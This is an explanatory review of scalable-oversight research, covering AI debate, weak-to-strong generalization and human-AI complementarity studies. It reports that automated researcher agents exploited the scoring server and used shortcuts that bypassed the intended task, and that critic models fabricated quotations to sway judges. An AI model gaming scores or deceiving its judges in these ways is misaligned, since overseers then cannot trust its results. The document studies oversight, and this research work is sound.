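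In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

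Random guessing would have produced more than half of the improvement from debate, because each question had two possible answers and a guess would be right about 50% of the time. These judges lacked information, as those of Michael and colleagues did, but they had no verified quotations to rely on. They had to decide which of two confident accounts of an unfamiliar subject was true. That may be why they answered 58% of questions correctly, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

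People's confidence after the debate gave some indication of their accuracy. Across the debate and deliberation groups, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate together beforehand brought no further improvement.

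Model judges had mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and that the models probably already had most of these facts. That would explain why the larger models gained little, but not why Gemma got so much worse. Gemma seems to have been unable to tell which arguments justified changing its answer.

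### What the judge must still be able to do

A judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to judge solutions to it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but with a critic's help it judged solutions to the same puzzles well. It did need to follow a specific objection and check it against the grids.

The weakened judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues often failed at the simpler task of checking quotations. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them even though it had the solution. Made-up quotations could not have fooled the judges in the 2023 experiment, because the software verified every quotation. A developer can compensate for some of a judge's weaknesses by having a program confirm quotations or run the test that a critic proposes. The judge must still decide whether an accurate quotation or a failed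 test settles the question.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test in advance, on a small sample of tasks with known answers, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The sample has to come from the kind of work the judge will oversee, since the gpt-oss judge gained nothing from debate on programming but did better with debate than with consultancy on mathematics. Developers may not have the reliable answers this test needs for work such as designing experiments or choosing a research direction.

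## Can a stronger model learn what a weaker supervisor meant?

Formal checking, amplification and debate all try to make the supervisor's verdicts more reliable. Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains the stronger model on flawed verdicts and relies on it to learn what the supervisor meant. A pupil who knows what a scale sounds like can learn a tune from a teacher who sings a little flat. Similarly, the model may already be able to recognize what its supervisor wants, so the training labels may only have to distinguish that from the other things it can recognize.

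### Labels from a small model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model, usually called the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling.

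They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student's PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matched the small model would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers would score 1.

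The experiments covered three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred. Students beat their teachers almost everywhere. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. In chess, the student recovered more than 40% when the teacher was close to it in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Training in several steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the chess results. Students did worst at predicting people's preferences, with a PGR of about 10%, which is a bad sign for RLHF because its reward model has to make these predictions.

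A student can perform poorly even with a respectable PGR. In the example with a PGR of 0.5, the student still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Computing PGR also requires the correct answers, so a developer can't compute it for work that nobody can check.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose an appraiser estimates the prices of thousands of houses, and a model learns to price houses from his estimates. Houses look better to him in sunny photographs, so he prices them $20,000 too high when the photograph is sunny and $20,000 too low when it is rainy. The model uses only floor area and street, which are all that matter to the correct price. If half the houses of each floor area on each street have sunny photographs, his errors cancel out. The model then learns the correct prices and is more accurate than the appraiser, although it was never trained on a correct price.

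A model that also notices the weather can match his estimates more closely by adding $20,000 for sunshine. It then repeats his mistake.

Now suppose the appraiser has never thought about flooding, and overprices every house near the river by $50,000. The model may be able to predict which streets flood. If it had been trained on actual sale prices, it would have learned to lower its estimates for those streets. The appraiser's estimates contain no such discount, so the model learns to ignore flooding when it estimates prices.

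Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general result along these lines. In their analysis, each model has a fixed way of describing its inputs, called its representations, and training only determines how much weight each part of the description gets. The student falls short of its ceiling to the extent that the task depends on things its main representations capture but the teacher's don't, such as flood risk. Mistakes that the student's main representations can't express, like the appraiser's mistakes about the weather, don't carry over, even if the student fits the mistaken labels in its training data perfectly. Xue and colleagues used the result to develop a measure that can be computed without correct answers. It correlated strongly with student performance in experiments with 52 language models and 150 smaller networks.

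*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, comes to a similar conclusion. It finds that a student can filter out random noise in its teacher's labels, but that whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to supervise a superhuman system this way, because people want such a system mainly for its understanding of things they don't understand.

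When filtering works, it can work very well. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a simple kind of network in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions in the same model, the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

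A student can also outperform its teacher by combining what it knows with what the teacher knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ask how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. If both models answer the same 45 out of 100 questions correctly, then at least one of them is correct on 60 + 70 − 45 = 85. A student that learned from the teacher and kept some of what it already knew could therefore score higher than either model did at the start.

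### Mistakes that form a pattern

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by making several equally accurate sets of labels. When they flipped labels at random, the student was much more accurate than the labels it had learned from. When the teacher used only a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce every label and hardly improved on the teacher. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's label into each question so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

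More training can make the student copy more of its teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image-recognition networks with plenty of data. The student corrected wrong labels early in training, and further training could undo the improvement. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

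They had more success when they changed the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those contradict the labels. In the house example, this would let the model keep predicting that flooding lowers the price. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it rewards confidence whether or not the student is right, and on some datasets it didn't help or made results worse. The research group EleutherAI later tried a range of methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this one.

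Burns and colleagues also trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, to simulate a supervisor who labels only the cases she is sure of. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. In language tasks, though, large models trained on the easy examples often did well on the rest.

Correct labels may also be more useful after a large model has trained on a small model's flawed ones. On some of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct answers on the large model's internal representations was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 78% when the large model had first trained on the small model's labels. Training the whole large model on correct answers gave 82%. The flawed labels apparently made the right distinction easier to find in the large model's representations, even though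 its own answers still repeated many of the small model's mistakes.

### Nine Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents were much better than its researchers at finding methods for this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. The teacher, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student, a Qwen model with four billion, mainly had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

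Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and reached a PGR of 0.23, less than a quarter of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97, almost the whole gap. This cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers were tuning known methods and the agents were free to invent new ones.

Each agent had its own workspace and could run experiments, post findings to a shared forum, and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking at the student's internal representations or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse when they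 had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea with a small experiment before committing to it.

Many of their methods use the student to look for suspect labels, which requires no correct answers. One checks whether examples that the student represents as similar have the same label, and trains only on the half that fit best. Another checks that the student is consistent, so that if it gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B, it gives B a 30% chance when their order is swapped.

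A third method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of comparison and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher chooses A. On comparisons like this one, the teacher chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

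(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

so the method now slightly favours B, against the teacher's label. If the student had no opinion and started at 50%, the result would be 0.67, and the teacher's label would stand.

### Did the methods transfer?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the best method on two tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. The method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

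A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, brought an improvement of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that combines the teacher's labels with the student's opinion. They explain that the model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example where the student starts at 50%. They had asked the model only for a one-letter answer and suspect, though nobody has yet shown, that letting it reason first would have produced stronger preferences.

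The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so luck on that test partly determined which methods they chose. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, although the researchers readjusted the settings for each task.

### Raising the score without the teacher

Some of the agents' best scores had nothing to do with learning from a weaker supervisor. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, the student was supposed to predict whether a program was right, but an agent ran the programs on tests instead and read off the results. Anthropic caught these entries and disqualified them.

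Neither trick would count as cheating in ordinary life, where anyone who wants to know whether a program works should run it. But the researchers were using mathematics and code as substitutes for work that nobody can test, where an agent couldn't have used either trick. PGR measures how often the student is right, but not how it came to be right. Like the simple program tests in the earlier RLHF experiment, it was a valid measure that didn't cover everything the researchers meant.

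Agents also found ways to exploit the scoring server. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because the shortcuts worked on those questions too.

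A developer who supervises agents by their scores therefore needs people who can read a method and recognize when it doesn't do what the developer intended. People can do this for now. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if developers keep rewarding agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to produce methods that people can follow.

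The score also came from correct answers that the researchers had hidden from the agents. Anthropic hopes that methods found this way will eventually train models to judge work that has no answer key, such as research plans. The best method lost half its PGR when moved from chat to code, and moving to work without an answer key would be a much bigger change.

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to counter ten problems that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly. Anthropic notes that such evaluations only approximate how a model misbehaves in real use, and that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

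### Critiques instead of labels

A weaker supervisor can point out a possible problem in an answer instead of judging the whole answer. For example, correctly noticing that the answer leaves out a condition is often easier than finding the solution, and a more capable model can then work out the rest.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model criticized a larger model's answers, and the larger model then revised them. The critic could solve only 40% of 60 problems from a mathematics competition by itself, yet the larger model went from 43 correct answers to 45. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. That difference makes sense, because a weak model can notice that an essay is too short more easily than it can find a mistake in quantum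 mechanics.

Some of the improvement probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the critique. The researchers compared revised answers with fresh attempts, but not with revisions that the larger model made without a critic. They also tested bad critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the instruction test, the model found a correct answer within 16 attempts 88.0% of the time with these bad critiques and 77.8% of the time with no critique. On the science questions, it did slightly worse with the bad critiques than with none.

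Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would have after a useful critique. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a different set of science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Their method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. A developer therefore needs the correct answers to use the weak critic's feedback for training, and could also use those answers to train the model directly.

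### Using debate to improve the labels

The stronger model can also help its teacher before learning from it. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers to each question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions, the debates and the correct answers. The smaller model then used new debates to label new questions, and the larger model learned from those labels.

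| Task | Weak model | Student without debate | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR without / with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% / 76% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% / 69% |
| Everyday situations | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% / 57% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% / 70% |

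The largest gain in accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, because the gaps are so small that even a high PGR represents little improvement. On the last task, guessing would be right about half the time, so the student recovered 70% of a very small gap. Debate still beat consultancy on all four tasks.

Much of the gain came from averaging the verdicts of four weak models, each of which had seen different debates. With a single weak model, accuracy on the science questions was 91.7%, barely above the result without debate. With four models that had all seen the same debates, it was 91.8%. Averaging reduces only the mistakes that the models don't share, and seeing different debates presumably led them to make different mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect averaging to help: a strong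 student is more likely to beat its weak teacher when its predictions are close to the teacher's average prediction across training runs.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

A developer choosing among supervisors may do better with a less accurate one, as the house example shows. Suppose one appraiser misprices every house by $20,000 because of the weather in its photograph. His average squared error, in thousands of dollars, is 20² = 400. Another overprices the one house in ten near the river by $50,000 and prices the rest correctly, so his average squared error is 0.1 × 50² = 250. The second appraiser is more accurate, but a model that uses only floor area and street would learn to ignore flooding from him, whereas it would learn correct prices from the first.

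Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put this into a formula for the simplest kind of student they study:

student's error = the error it would have with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

They describe two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Suppose the student would have an error of 2 with correct labels, and the teacher's error of 5 consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can represent only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its teacher's, while a student that can represent only the larger part has a higher error of 2 + 4 = 6.

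No amount of unlabelled data can settle which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' predictions and the resulting students are identical, but the correct answers and the best way to combine the teachers differ. Comparing the two appraisers' estimates would show that they disagree about riverside houses, but not who is right.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose which teacher the model should learn from. In Li and Cai's analysis, the expected loss from choosing imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n for m teachers and n correct labels. Choosing among five teachers therefore takes about four times as many labels as choosing between two, however complicated the student is. This is encouraging for grounded input, because a person who could never label a whole training set might still supply enough labels to make the choice. The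 labels must cover the cases where the teachers' mistakes matter, though, and a small random sample could easily miss the riverside houses. The analysis also covers only students that learn in a linear way, and all the experiments used artificial data, so nobody knows how often the most accurate supervisor of a real language model is the wrong choice.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

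Most of these experiments use a small model as the weak supervisor. This is cheap, and researchers can check the results against answers they already have. But small models and people make different kinds of mistakes.

Language models learn from so much human writing that a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It has no comparable training data for the mistakes of a small language model. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but this may only mean that another model's mistakes are hard to learn. PGR fell almost to zero in the test where the student could read its teacher's verdict, and that test may be closer to supervision by people. A model that learns to predict its supervisor's verdict and gives that as its answer would fail in the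 same way.

The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training text included human writing about many of the tasks. A superhuman model would need to show abilities that no one had demonstrated for it. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had been trained without labels. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a student whose ceiling was 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, a PGR of about 0.42. Some of the effect therefore remains without human examples, although recognizing photographs is not a superhuman ability.

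The small models had also learned their task from correct answers, whereas a person who judges research plans may never find out which of her past judgments were right. The experiments measured only how often the trained model gave the right label. Burns and colleagues did not test what would happen if a developer used it as a reward model and another system searched for answers it rates highly. Rare mistakes do the most damage under that kind of search.

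In other ways a small model is a poorer supervisor than a person. It labels every example it receives, whereas a person can decline to answer, look something up or ask what the question means. A person also has authority over the goal, which a small model lacks. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether the results hold with human supervisors who are much weaker than the model, such as eight-year-olds labelling examples for the strongest models available.

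## What can people add when the model is better than they are?

Some researchers test human supervisors directly instead of using a small model in their place. They give participants a model that is better at a task than they are, and compare the people alone, the model alone, and the two together. If the pair does no better than the model, a developer would do at least as well by accepting the model's answers without human review.

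People get some things right that models get wrong. But they tend to adopt a model's mistakes once they have seen its answer, and nobody has found a general way to tell when to trust a person's answer over the model's.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study how to oversee superhuman systems before any existed. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. When the ordinary people think they have succeeded, the experts grade the results.

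Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of debunked research and uninformed chatter. She asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or textbook.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from school to professional level. Another had five minutes for each question about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

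| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's assisted answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model clearly did better than people or the model alone. These figures cover four people per task because Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they weren't weaker supervisors. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it also made the experiment less likely to show cases where the model failed to help.

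Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People overseeing a superhuman system won't have that feedback, but it seems to have mattered little here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second half of the work. More worryingly, people became overconfident. When the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

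### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined the chat records to find out why the pairs had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had found the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, longer conversations should have helped them get the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

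A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can score much higher than either would alone. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 exam questions and guesses among four options on the other 60. Alone, she gets about 40 + 15 = 55 right. Suppose also that the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies it on the 60 questions she doesn't know, she gets about 40 + 39 = 79 right without judging any of its answers. The real gain would be smaller because a model tends to know the same easy facts that people do, and she adds nothing if a better model already knows all 40 of her answers.

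The short conversations don't prove that people followed this rule, since people probably also ask more about harder questions. But because of those conversations, the exam result is only weak evidence that people can tell when a model is wrong.

The results on the story questions are more encouraging, because Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of those conversations and their success. Participants said they had asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, or looked for a distinctive word the model had used. Searching the story is a form of observation, and it would be just as sound with a more capable model, as long as a passage settles the question.

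### Corrections in both directions

Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few participants would know anything about. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. For every participant, the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave a first answer, questioned the model, and answered again. The instructions included the tactics that people in the earlier experiment had recommended, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

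Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but someone who copied the model every time would have scored 75%. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. To finish at 71%, they must also have incorrectly answered about 100 of the 576 questions it got right.

Of the 72 successes, 20 happened simply because the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or both. A model that was consistently wrong, or good at deceiving people, would give participants fewer contradictions to catch.

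Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better, without doing correspondingly worse on the rest. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

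### Research after reading the answer

These participants could consult only the model. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check its claims online. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, a participant gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of research. GPT-4's answers and reasoning were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

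The group without suggestions scored 74% and the group with suggestions scored 73%, so neither did better than the model. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

Online research gives a weaker supervisor information that doesn't depend on the model, such as a legal website's account of the law, but participants came out of it more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Paying later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief. For example, a model's faulty argument about hearsay may still define hearsay correctly. If the argument leads someone to look up the definition, her observation is grounded but confirms only that one step, though she may feel that it confirms the conclusion.

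Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held good researchers back. Still, developers can use disagreements between the model and people who formed their opinions without it to decide where to look, which they can't do with opinions borrowed from the model.

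In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that these results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. But the results do fit a wider pattern. They cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 earlier experiments, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

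### Using people where the model is unsure

If people and a model make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity, a good way of combining their answers could beat both. In one approach, called hybridization or routing, the people and the model answer separately and a rule chooses between their answers. People can't copy the model because they never see its answer.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made this work for fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written and careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. For each sentence, an AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of ordinary human raters.

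People did better, however, on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. There they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points,

to 89.3%.

The researchers next tried to help people with those difficult sentences by showing different groups different parts of the AI's work. Unaided individual raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better when it was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations improved to 79.3% when it was right and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, at 64.0%. As in the debates where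 software verified every quotation, a rater could rely on the quoted words being on the web page even if the AI had misunderstood them.

With this evidence, and several raters voting on each sentence, the combination reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since raters could take part more than once. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. In that round, the evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflated it slightly.

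### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suited this method because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with GPT-5-mini on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting liars. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, so combining their answers could have raised accuracy by almost nine points. It rose by 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little sign of when to ask a person.

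Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. On the items where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It did not help on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The researchers think the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. A person can answer all such subtasks correctly without considering whether the AI is being deceptive.

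Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study of tasks that resemble real oversight. In July and August 2026 they collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether a model was lying or an agent was sabotaging its task, and others whether a plan was dangerous or a claim about another culture was true. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different items:

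| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would be right 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of the time. A second AI model would have been less useful than a person. On the held-out test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect choice between people and either model. People's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other, and people had relatively more to contribute on deception questions.

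### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no indication of Sonnet's top choice. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, completed the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Three candidate answers | Subtasks |
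|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on items the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy on items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy with help (62.5% without) | 61.7% | 64.5% |

With the subtasks, people agreed with the model more often, which raised their overall accuracy because the model was usually right. But they caught far fewer of its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the reason for having a supervisor. On detailed plans that were unsafe, for example, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might wrongly conclude that the subtasks had made people better supervisors.

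Sonnet's alternative answers rarely helped raters avoid its mistakes. On a set of questions about lying, when the answer it ranked first was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Hiding the ranking did not solve this, perhaps because Sonnet's arguments for its top answer were also stronger. Subtasks failed for a different reason. On the questions about other cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters could only review its work.

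These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues call them observational because they collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so the people who received help may have differed from those who didn't. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could on two of the eight sets of questions. On one of those two, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with the candidate answers, and worse advice may explain much of that drop. But this study isn't the only evidence for the pattern. Jain and colleagues also found that raters who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict repeated its errors.

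### Whom to believe

The 12.7% of items on which people could have corrected the model are useful only if something picks them out. Any rule for choosing changes accuracy by

the share of the model's errors it corrects − the share of its right answers it replaces with wrong ones.

Always accepting the committee's answer corrects the 12.7% of cases where only the committee was right but loses the 15.5% where only the model was right, so accuracy is 2.8 points lower than the model's alone. A rule for when to accept the committee's answer improves accuracy only if it accepts that answer in more cases where only the committee was right than cases where only the model was right.

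Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each case, the results averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was more accurate. Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Agreement within the human committees was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. A rule based on confidence also never sends a person the items on which the model is confidently wrong.

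For a small open model, the researchers could also look inside the network for signs that an answer was wrong. This helped on some tasks, but no method consistently beat the better of the two alone.

They suggest showing people evidence instead of conclusions, as Jain and colleagues did, or having people commit to an answer before they see any advice. Either might preserve the independent judgments that assistance seems to destroy. When the person and the model disagree, a developer would still have to choose between them, and so far only fact-checking has offered a good way to choose.

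### Saying what the answer is not

A person who can't say which answer is right may still be able to say that one of them is wrong. A cardiologist may not recognize a patient's disease but may be certain that it isn't a heart disease. Researchers call a label that names a wrong option a complementary label, a term unrelated to complementarity between people and models. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these labels to measure how accurate a model is on questions that no single expert can answer.

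The method needs multiple-choice questions and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer belongs to her field. If she says yes, the researcher has the correct answer. If she says no, the researcher has a complementary label, which rules out her option, and can check whether the model chose it.

Let K be the number of options and q the share of questions with complementary labels on which the model avoided the ruled-out option. Yin and colleagues estimate the model's accuracy, A, as

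A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose every illness belongs to one of four fields: heart, lungs, nerves or digestion. Specialists have ruled out their own field for 300 patients, and the model chose the ruled-out field for 30 of them. Then q is 270/300 = 0.9, and the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

For any patient, three of the four fields are wrong, and the specialist who said no was equally likely to come from any of the three. She therefore exposes one in three of the model's wrong answers, so 30 exposed mistakes suggest about 90 in total, which is 30% of 300.

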